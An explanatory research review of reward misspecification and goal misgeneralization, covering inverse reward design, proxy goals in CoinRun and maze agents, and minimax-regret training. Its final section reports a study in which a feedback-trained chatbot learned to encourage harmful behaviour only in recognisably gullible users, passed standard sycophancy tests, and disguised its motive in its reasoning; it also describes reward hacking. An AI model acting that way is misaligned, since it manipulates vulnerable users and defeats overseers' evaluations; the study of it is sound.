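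They tested this with 30 people on gridworlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants saw the desired behaviour and adjusted sliders to reproduce it, either in one environment at a time or in all of them together. The researchers then measured regret in new environments. Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret than the usual method of writing one reward for all the environments. Participants also rated independent design much easier, and most of their difficulty with the usual method seems to have come from having to satisfy every environment at once.

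To check whether the inference alone explained the lower regret, Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the jointly written rewards. This helped, but independent design still did significantly better. One limitation is that, unlike real designers, participants did not have to decide what good behaviour looked like.

In further gridworld studies that varied the training environments, independent design had its clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole set. Environments in which few rewards produced the right behaviour were harder to design for, but they led to lower regret because they ruled out more candidates. This is a reason to choose training environments that distinguish between candidate rewards rather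 than simply add more environments.

A hazard can also be present in training and still be missing from the written reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that shops for flights. Alice dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalise them. The program still picks the right flight in training because a $7 nonstop flight is best. Her reward shows only that she prefers this flight to the others, not how she ranks the rest.

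The method asks the designer to choose between small sets of rewards, selected so that her answer is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. For example, she compares a reward that would pick an $8 daytime flight with one that would pick a $6 overnight flight. She chooses the first, so the program learns that avoiding the overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2. Comparing rewards in pairs can reveal a complete ranking, which gives the program more information than her choice of the best one, since five rewards can be ranked in 120 ways.

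Mindermann and colleagues ran the method on a flight-shopping task with 100 flights and on a navigation task with 20 objects on a 10 × 10 grid. Each experiment used one training environment, 100 test environments, 20 questions and a simulated person who sometimes answered wrongly. Even randomly chosen small questions gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Well-chosen questions did better and often identified the true reward completely. The researchers had not tested whether real people would answer as accurately as the simulated person.

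Neither method solves the original lava problem. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, because every answer is about behaviour in that environment. They suggest designing new environments to ask about. That would raise α above zero, but only for hazards that a person or search procedure includes.

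### Objections and replies

Inverse reward design can only find a reward that is among its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose only features are the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, an equal mix of the two. Under a linear reward with no constant term, the target's value must equal the sum of the values of lava and grass. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2, more than the target. The robot would be confident about lava's value without good reason, and planning for the worst case would not help, because no candidate penalises lava.

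Mindermann and colleagues found this kind of false confidence in their experiments. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the program considered only linear rewards, it became nearly certain of its answer but still had high regret in new environments. Including rewards that depended on combinations among the candidates fixed the problem, even though the questions still used only linear rewards. Widening the set of candidates is therefore a partial solution, because someone still has to choose the features used to build them.

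*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) makes that choice more systematic. Its method starts with a plain-language description of the task, derives the basic objectives and ways to measure them, and selects a small set of measurements as reward features. It then fits the weights using people's preferences. A designer who lists "avoid damage to the robot" as an objective might cover lava without thinking of it, if the chosen measurement also works on lava.

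The model of the designer may also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that her errors are random, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than standard models allow. One of those models uses the same exponential form as the formula for P(u | w). The robot may also be mistaken about which options the designer had. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* examines this problem on another lava grid.

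These errors matter more when lava was present and Alice failed to react to it than when α is exactly zero. If she judges rewards only by what the robot does on maps without lava, her accuracy does not affect the lava weight, as in the worked example.

Another objection is that caution can block useful action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. In the worked example, the robot would take up to ten extra steps to avoid a lava cell that might be harmless. If every route crossed something new, planning for the worst case could lead it to stay still.

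They suggest asking the designer. If the robot asks Alice about the lava and she answers correctly, it crosses when lava is harmless and takes the detour otherwise. Its average value is then 12, compared with 10 for always taking the detour and 9 for always crossing. Hadfield-Menell proves more generally that if asking is free and the person always decides correctly, a robot never does worse on average by letting her decide, and does strictly better when it is unsure whether an action would help or harm.

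Asking helps less when people make mistakes. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, the robot's average value from asking is 12 − 5e, so asking is better than the detour only when e is below 40 percent. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Asking also takes time, which a robot already on the lava may not have.

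Finally, Z(w) is slow to compute because it includes every reward the designer could have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One replaces the full set of rewards with a random sample. The other treats the written reward as if it were κ demonstrations of good behaviour and applies inverse reinforcement learning, an established method for inferring a reward from demonstrations.

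Small questions need less computation because the sum covers only the few rewards on offer. For questions drawn from a fixed pool, Mindermann and colleagues did all the planning in advance. Their most computationally demanding questions, which let the person set individual weights, took a few seconds each on one graphics processor. These savings make the method practical for small grids, but they do not show that it would work for a system whose training alone takes weeks.

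### Reward uncertainty in recent work

Recent research still assumes that an agent should not fully trust its written reward, but often describes the uncertainty differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy. It trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward with that correlation. This method needs no model of the designer, so there is no κ to estimate.

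Whether this protects against lava depends on where the correlation is measured. If it is measured only in situations that some reference policy visits, as in *Correlated Proxies*, and that policy never meets lava, then a reward that penalises lava fits as well as one that ignores it, so the worst case will include the penalty. One version of the method also assumes that the true reward is linear in known features. This lets designers see which features an agent is vulnerable to, but the objection about missing candidates then applies again.

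*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a related approach and discounts uncertain rewards. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses the wider problem that the available evidence may fit several rewards. The unseen lava penalty is a simple case of this problem.

In the model Marklund and colleagues use to derive their results on catastrophe, the agent also doesn't know the true reward. The model assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy provides no further information about the environment in which the agent will act. Alice's reward fits this assumption when she writes it before anyone knows about the lava. A robot that averaged over her possible intentions would still fit the model, because it would be maximising a single fixed reward, the average.

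## How often must training show the proxy and the true goal apart?

An agent can learn a proxy goal even when its reward is correct. Only distinguishing environments, where the proxy and the true goal lead to different behavior, can then correct the agent. Their share of training, α, controls how much evidence the agent gets against the proxy. In several small games with standard training, the α needed for the agent to learn the true goal ranged from about 1 percent to about 10 percent.

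### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent that ignored its coin on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" called for the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

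They then trained a series of agents on mixes in which some levels had a randomly placed coin, and tested each agent on levels where every coin was random. This varied α and kept β close to 1. The smallest nonzero share they tried, 2 percent, made failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. In the paper's usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2 percent is about 2,000 levels. They tested no shares between 0 and 2 percent, so we can't tell from this experiment where the improvement begins.

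An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a random coin missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin seems to have influenced their route somewhat. But the measure counts a failure only when the agent reaches the end without the coin, so an agent that died more often on the way would appear to have a better goal. The researchers recorded deaths and dead ends, but on the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end.

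"Go right" also describes what the agent learned only approximately. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward at the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was present. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall. Placing coins at random separates both proxies from the true goal, but a designer who had thought of only one proxy might choose training levels that don't separate the other from it.

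In the same paper's maze game, a mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. The mouse did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but to the researchers' surprise it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

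This result shows a limit of α as a measure, because a high share of distinguishing environments is weak protection if the proxy and the true goal disagree only slightly in them. Once the region has more than a few cells, the cheese is rarely in the exact corner, so most training mazes are distinguishing. But the cheese is always near the corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner before looking for the cheese loses little reward.

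The third game, keys and chests, is based on a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one to open each chest, and only chests earn reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Only the ratio changed in the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

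A low score in a new environment could also mean that the agent has lost its skills. To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues estimate whether a path more likely came from an agent pursuing some reward or from a "device" that responds to its observations by a fixed rule. On a 20 × 20 grid, a path to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9 percent of being goal-directed, compared with 7 percent for a random path. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the test supports the measure but doesn't show how trained agents behave. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

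### When a proxy goal passes for the true goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalized these examples into a problem they call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. An environment is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal under the proxy loses more than C in true return there. Such environments have probability α in training and a higher probability β in deployment. All other environments in both distributions are non-distinguishing. Both rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and the policy observes which environment it is in.

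Training rarely finds the best policy, so in the model it may produce any policy whose average true reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible average. Theorem 1 states that if α is at most ε, at least one policy within this tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly everywhere and loses more than βC on average in deployment.

The proof constructs such a policy. In non-distinguishing environments, the policy maximizes the proxy, which by definition also earns the best true reward. In each C-distinguishing environment, it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than C, which exists by definition. In training, the constructed policy loses nothing in a share 1 − α of environments and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of environments, so its average loss exceeds βC.

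Suppose the cheese is out of its corner in 0.5 percent of training mazes and the tolerance is 1 percent. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so it can pass training. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the same mouse could lose more than 0.9 on average.

The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible. Other policies within the tolerance send the agent to the cheese, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which kind of policy the agent is more likely to learn.

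A proxy goal can also survive when α is larger than ε, and the less damage it does per distinguishing environment, the larger α can be. A policy that loses ℓ on average in these environments loses αℓ in training, which is within the tolerance as long as α is at most ε/ℓ. With ε at 0.01, the proxy survives up to a share of 2 percent if ℓ is 0.5, and up to 10 percent if ℓ is 0.1.

### How much regret can remain after training

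The same arithmetic gives a converse bound, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not state. Let D be the average regret in distinguishing environments, and suppose for now that the agent has no regret in any others. Its average regret in training is αD. If this is at most ε, then D is at most ε/α. If deployment contains the same distinguishing environments in the same proportions to one another, average regret there is

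βD ≤ (β/α)ε.

For a tolerance of 0.01 and a deployment in which every environment is distinguishing, the bound gives these values:

| Training share α | Greatest possible deployment regret |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1.00 |

At a training share α of 1 percent, the bound equals the largest possible loss, so good training performance guarantees nothing about deployment. At 10 percent, it guarantees at least a moderately good result. An agent can reach the bound. For example, a mouse that misses the cheese in one in ten distinguishing mazes has an average loss of 0.01 when α is 10 percent and 0.1 when every maze is distinguishing.

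The bound depends on ε/α, so a designer can lower it by showing the agent a larger share of distinguishing environments or by training it more thoroughly. If those environments make up 0.1 percent of training, the tolerance ε would have to fall to 0.0001 to keep deployment regret at or below 0.1.

The assumption that ordinary environments cause no regret is unnecessary. When the share of distinguishing environments rises from α to β, ordinary environments become less common, so any regret there counts for less in deployment than in training. For a given ε, the worst case is still that all the regret comes from distinguishing environments.

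The other assumption does matter because D, like the conditional harm rate in the two-type model, is an average over different kinds of environment and can change when their proportions change. If the cheese was always within a few cells of the corner in training, a low D is weak evidence about mazes where the cheese is on the far side.

Raising α too far weakens the guarantee for ordinary environments. When the share of distinguishing environments falls between training and deployment, ordinary environments become more common, and the factor in the bound becomes (1 − β)/(1 − α). At α = 1 there is no guarantee, because the agent has never trained in an ordinary environment. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of keys and chests, agents trained only on mazes with many keys did worse on mazes with few.

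### How ordinary training performs

The standard way to train on varied environments is domain randomisation. The program draws a batch of environments from a fixed distribution, lets the agent act in them, updates the agent's policy and repeats. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this method on three maze games adapted from Langosco and colleagues. Each maze was a 13 × 13 grid with walls in about a quarter of its cells, and an episode lasted at most 128 steps.

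They trained agents with α between 0.00001 and 0.1, and also with α at 0 and 1. They then tested every agent on distinguishing mazes, so that β was close to 1. Ordinary training needed roughly these shares to avoid goal misgeneralization:

| Game | Ordinary maze | Distinguishing maze | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
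| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

At lower shares, agents still did well on ordinary mazes. On distinguishing mazes, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They still had the skills they needed, so their low scores came mainly from pursuing the wrong goal.

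In the corner game, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7 percent of the mazes meant to distinguish the proxy from the true goal. The mouse learns nothing from these mazes, so the effective α is slightly lower than the stated one. For the same reason, even a perfect mouse would fail some of the tests.

In the two cheese games, agents trained for 200 million steps, on 256 mazes at a time for 128 steps each, or about 1.5 million mazes. When 1 percent of the mazes were distinguishing, agents saw about 15,000 of them, yet the mouse in the corner game still learned the wrong goal. A designer who repairs a flaw as soon as she sees it would have needed only one such maze. In training, each failure leads to only a small correction among many updates that reinforce running to the corner.

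In the dish game, the threshold depends heavily on how the agent perceives the maze. The agent receives a stack of grids that mark the positions of the walls, the mouse, the cheese and the dish. The researchers included six identical grids for the dish and only one for the cheese, to make the dish a more tempting goal. When they used one grid for each, all training methods were fairly robust even at small values of α. The extra dish grids made ordinary training fail much more readily, even though the mix of mazes was the same. The 1 percent figure therefore applies to one particular design, and could be very different for another version of the same game.

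Longer training also helps, as we would expect from the bound if longer training lowers ε. In the dish game at a share of 0.1 percent, the mouse gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns, even when it continued to 1.5 billion steps.

The size of the loss does not explain the thresholds by itself. In keys and chests, an agent that hoards keys may still open the chests later. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these games, a delay of 30 steps reduces a chest's reward by about 3 percent, so it is unsurprising that this proxy goal persisted at fairly high shares. But an agent that ignores the cheese in the corner game loses the whole reward, and that game had about the same threshold.

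Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the CoinRun result shows that a share of 2 percent prevents goal misgeneralization. The original claim is weaker, since Langosco and colleagues report a large improvement at 2 percent and further gains at higher shares. The two teams also used different games and measured success differently, so the 2 and 10 percent figures do not measure the same quantity.

### Minimax regret

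Changing the training objective can reduce the dependence on α. A mouse that always runs perfectly to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. A second mouse that goes to the cheese, but moves a little clumsily, has a regret of 0.02 in every maze. If the cheese is out of the corner in 0.1 percent of training mazes, the average regret is 0.001 for the first mouse and 0.02 for the second, so training to minimise average regret favours the first.

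Now suppose that an adversary can choose the mix of mazes after seeing the mouse. It would give the first mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, for a regret of 1. It could not push the second above 0.02. Choosing the policy that does best against such an adversary is called minimising the maximum expected regret, or minimax expected regret:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π, Λ).

Here Λ is any distribution over the environments, and G(π, Λ) is the expected regret of policy π under that distribution. The idea goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 work on decision theory.

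Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that any policy within ε of the best on this objective has expected regret of at most ε in deployment. This bound no longer includes the factor β/α, so it is the same for every shift within the given set of environments.

Because the policy can see which environment it is in, a single policy can behave optimally in all of them. That policy has zero regret under every mix, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The deployment mix is one the adversary could have chosen, so regret in deployment is also at most ε.

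Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best return under every possible mix must be within ε of the best on the minimax objective. A designer who wants protection against all shifts therefore has to find a policy that comes this close on the minimax objective, by whatever training method. If the adversary finds mixes whose regret is up to η below the maximum, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

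The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything relevant. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy is best in both, and a mouse that guesses has an average regret of 0.5. An adversary can always force this loss, so the minimax objective does not reward the mouse for reducing its regret below 0.5 in other mazes. If deployment consists only of those other mazes, regret could be as high as 0.5 + ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to refinements of the objective that keep improving the agent in other mazes once the unavoidable loss has reached its minimum.

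If the adversary looks for low reward instead of high regret, the easiest way for it to succeed is to wall off the cheese from the mouse. When the researchers tried this in the corner game, about 80 percent of the mazes the adversary kept in most runs were impossible to solve, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary mazes. The resulting agents could not reliably solve even ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could do better, so an adversary that measures regret correctly has no reason to keep it.

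### Replaying and editing mazes

No program can search every possible mix, so practical methods approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that keep a store of 4,096 mazes where the agent's regret appears high.

Robust prioritised level replay alternates between two steps. In one, it draws new mazes from the normal training mix, estimates the agent's regret on them without updating the agent, and adds the mazes with the highest estimates to a store. In the other, it trains the agent on mazes from the store and updates their estimates. The agent can therefore train many times on a rare distinguishing maze that it would see only once in ordinary training.

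The other method, ACCEL, also edits the mazes it has just used for training. It makes a dozen random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the results with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, the edits to the corner game never moved the cheese, so they could turn one distinguishing maze into many similar ones but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

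Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each maze. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has earned there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true maximum using shortest paths through the maze. That calculation is possible in a small game but not in most real tasks.

In most cases, the methods selected distinguishing mazes far more often than these mazes appeared in the original mix. In the corner game, all versions avoided goal misgeneralization when 1 percent of the mazes in the original mix were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. Ordinary training failed at 1 percent. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. In the dish game, most versions did better after 200 million training steps than ordinary training did after 1.5 billion.

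The runs that produced these gains took nearly twice as long, because the programs had to test mazes for the store as well as train the agents for the same number of steps as before.

The researchers also placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze layout from the corner game. Agents trained with stronger methods or higher shares of levels that separate the proxy from the true goal could reach it in more positions, but they still failed in some. This check used only one training run for each setting, so the exact positions where agents failed may be due to chance.

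As α approaches zero, the adversary has fewer distinguishing mazes to find, and at zero neither method can find any unless edits can create them. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, it prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, because the designer's editing rules had in effect put the missing mazes back. When edits could produce distinguishing mazes only at the original rate α, ACCEL did worse than when edits preserved each maze's type, because most edited copies of a distinguishing maze became ordinary ones.

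The adversary could also make use of training mazes with the cheese close to the corner. When the researchers restricted distinguishing training mazes to a region around the corner, agents from ordinary training did poorly on fully random mazes, whatever the region's size. The replay and editing methods raised the share of these restricted mazes and sometimes succeeded, so an adversary can partly compensate when the distinguishing environments in training are unlike those in deployment.

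### When the regret estimate misleads the adversary

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to how the estimate handles rare successes. Distinguishing mazes contain only three chests, so the agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. The best return on record then stays well below the true maximum, so the estimate understates the maze's regret.

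Suppose, for example, that the best route in a distinguishing maze earns 2.9, but an agent that hoards keys earns 2.6 every time. Its best past return is also 2.6, so its estimated regret is zero, while its true regret is 0.3. In an ordinary maze, its returns average 2.4 and its best is 2.8, so its estimated regret is 0.4. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary maze and discards the distinguishing one, which would have corrected the agent.

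An estimate based on the agent's own record is therefore least reliable when the agent keeps making the same mistake, as an agent with a proxy goal tends to do. The problem is smaller in the cheese games, probably because a mouse that wanders early in training sometimes finds the cheese, which adds a high return to the record.

ACCEL was misled more than simple replay, apparently because its greater flexibility let it move further towards the wrong mazes. With the true maximum, the same flexibility was an advantage. A stronger search guided by a biased regret estimate may therefore only find misleading environments faster. This complicates an argument for the approach by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who expect more capable AI systems to make adversaries that are better at finding or creating the rare situations that expose a proxy goal. That seems plausible if regret estimates improve as well.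 They suggest training a separate agent to estimate the best possible return, which could help if it does not share the first agent's mistake.

### If the reward is wrong or the environments are out of reach

Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward is reliable in environments that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary will look for situations in which the agent fails to maximise that wrong reward, and training will teach the agent to maximise it.

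*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that shows the difference. Their agent learned from a reward model that gave reward for progress towards a goal as well as for achieving it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent could earn the learned reward repeatedly by reaching the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely.

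The agent that hoarded keys also treated a means as an end, but it was rewarded only for chests. Mazes with many keys therefore penalised the hoarding, and training on enough of them corrected it. More practice on ladders would not correct the Atari agent, because it gets more reward for staying on them.

The methods also need access to distinguishing environments before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in these environments once the adversary has found them, but not that the designer knows which ones they are. They argue that simulators and learned models of the world now cover a wide range of situations, but the guarantee in Theorem 2 covers only shifts within that range. For cases where every available environment is non-distinguishing, they suggest other approaches, such as an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to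 do.

### Which goal an agent learns when training cannot decide

When α is zero, the reward fits several goals equally well, and the agent's goal depends on how it learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. In the simplest runs, the maze contained no other object, so "reach red things" and "reach crosses" earned the same reward. Other agents trained on two goals, one after the other. The researchers then placed pairs of objects in new mazes, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

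The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object. These predictions were correct for about 90 percent of pairs that they had not used to calculate the scores.

Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues had instead favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line. The preferred feature therefore depends on details of the agent and the task, and a designer cannot safely assume that a new agent will favour the same feature as an earlier one.

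Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even when they no longer earned reward. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences significantly. Brown and Young relate this to gradient starvation, in which one feature already predicts success, so training does little to make the agent use another.

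Something similar may happen with rare distinguishing environments. A mouse that already finds the cheese in 99 mazes out of 100 by running to the corner has little to gain from learning to look for it. Order may matter too. If early goals persist, distinguishing environments could help less at the end of training than at the beginning, even if their overall share is the same. Brown and Young did not vary α, so their experiments test neither possibility.

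Brown and Young developed a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. The method represents the preferences with a few variables and simulates training by moving each variable in the direction that raises training reward. Its predictions matched the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training sequence that the researchers had not used to fit it. They tested the method only on objects in small mazes. If it also worked for mixed environments, a designer could use it to estimate the necessary α before training.

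## What happens when the reward is wrong for only a few users?

When distinguishing environments are rare, a proxy goal can go uncorrected even if the reward is correct. But if the reward is wrong in those environments, it may be safer for them to be rare. For example, most users of a chatbot that learns from user approval may prefer honest advice, while a few give high ratings to answers that harm them, such as encouragement to keep gambling. Whether being few protects these users depends largely on whether the chatbot can tell them apart from everyone else.

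### When exploiting a minority pays

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Call a user exploitable if she rates a harmful answer above an honest one. Let α be the share of exploitable users in training. A harmful answer earns 1 point more than an honest one from an exploitable user and 0.5 points less from anyone else. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, switching from honest to harmful answers changes its average reward by

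α × 1 − (1 − α) × 0.5.

This is positive only when α is above one third. In general, with a gain of a and a loss of b, the threshold is b/(a + b). Below that threshold, the best policy is honest with everyone, so the majority's ratings protect the minority.

If the chatbot can recognise exploitable users, it can give harmful answers only to them. Its average reward then rises by α, which is positive whenever there are any exploitable users. The highest-reward policy therefore harms all of them, whether they make up half of the population or one in a thousand.

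A model usually can't recognize exploitable users perfectly. Suppose some cue, such as a turn of phrase, is r times as common among exploitable users as among others. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user with this cue is exploitable are rα/(1 − α). Exploiting her increases expected reward if these odds are better than one to two, so r has to exceed (1 − α)/(2α).

| Share of exploitable users | Reward change from exploiting everyone | Reward change from exploiting only exploitable users | Cue strength r needed |
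|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.25 | +0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.35 | +0.10 | 4.5 |
| 2% | −0.47 | +0.02 | 24.5 |
| 0.1% | −0.50 | +0.001 | 500 |

When 50 percent of users are exploitable, exploiting raises the chatbot's expected reward even without a cue. When the share is lower, the chatbot needs stronger evidence that a user is exploitable, which several weak cues together can provide. For example, five independent cues, each twice as common among exploitable users, have a combined strength of 32, which is enough when only 2 percent of users are exploitable.

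A chatbot also learns the harmful policy more slowly when exploitable users are rare. If learning it takes 1,000 conversations with exploitable users, the chatbot needs 2,000 conversations in total when α is 50 percent and 50,000 when α is 2 percent. A penalty for moving away from the original model, as in the three-answer example, gives rare users no extra protection, because it changes the best answer to a prompt by the same amount however few users send it. Real models cannot change their answers to one group without affecting their answers to others, so honest behavior learned from the majority may carry over to the minority.

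### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to single out such users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to be safe. A second language model simulated the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10 as the user would. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if the user had given a thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot to make the thumbs-up answers more likely and the thumbs-down answers less likely, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

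In the therapy-talk environment, users bring problems such as smoking, gambling, anger or theft to a chatbot therapist. Each conversation begins with a description of the user's age, job, history, habits of thought and character, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The descriptions of exploitable users, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", imply that they are gullible or depend too much on the chatbot. The other users are independent and make their own decisions. The simulated ratings also differ, because exploitable users reward encouragement of the harmful behaviour.

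When 2 percent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. In one example, two versions of a chef called Mateo, who had shouted at his assistant and snapped at his wife, sent the chatbot the same message. They differed only in their character traits. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offered to help him find its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

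The team also trained chatbots with larger shares of exploitable users, including 10, 50 and 100 percent. According to a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, the share made almost no difference to how much harm these users suffered. This matches the illustration for a chatbot that can recognise them. According to the post, the number of conversations with exploitable users matters more than their share. If so, a large service could reach a dangerous number with a tiny minority, since 0.01 percent of two million conversations is 200, the same as 2 percent of 10,000.

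### How much the cues matter

Describing a user as gullible makes it almost obvious that the user is exploitable. Williams and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with other cues, in which half of the users were exploitable.

In one variation, the researchers removed the memory but left clear hints in the user's message, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than in the original experiment. In another, the hints were so slight that the chatbot had trouble telling from one message which group a user belonged to, but it could tell by the second turn of the conversation. In a third, the groups differed only in colour. Exploitable users had some connection with red, such as a lucky armband, and the others had one with blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the users linked to red, again faster than in the original experiment. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible"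 may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

The most informative version for the threshold argument gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could identify exploitable users only from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of conversations with others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on the share of exploitable users, because when the chatbot is unsure about a user, the best response depends on the likely gain and the likely loss. They did not report results for this version with only 2 percent exploitable users, where, according to the illustration, uncertainty would make exploitation much less rewarding. The published version of the paper (2025) adds that targeting depends partly on how easy exploitable users are to identify.

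The 2 percent result is therefore strong evidence that being rare does not protect people whom a model can recognise, but weaker evidence about people it cannot tell apart from other users.

### Why standard tests barely moved

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models three standard tests, on which higher scores are worse. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One of these checks whether the model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether its comments on a poem or an argument change when the user gives an opinion of it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence in a toxic way.

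| Therapy-talk model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2 percent of users exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored about the same on the tests as the untrained model, or slightly better. The tests contain no gullible patients, so they never trigger the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, although no attacker planted this one.

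A more targeted test could help. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a member of the team guessed that scores on the same tests would be much worse if every prompt included the character traits of an exploitable user. But a tester has to know which traits to include, and someone outside the company that trained the model would have little reason to try a lucky red armband.

Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues had a chatbot trained with 10 percent exploitable users write out its reasoning privately before answering. Both the reasoning and the answers changed with the user. But in its reasoning, the chatbot almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user, and it rarely stated a harmful motive.

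### What the attempted remedies did

The first remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the test scores, as the last row of the table shows, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

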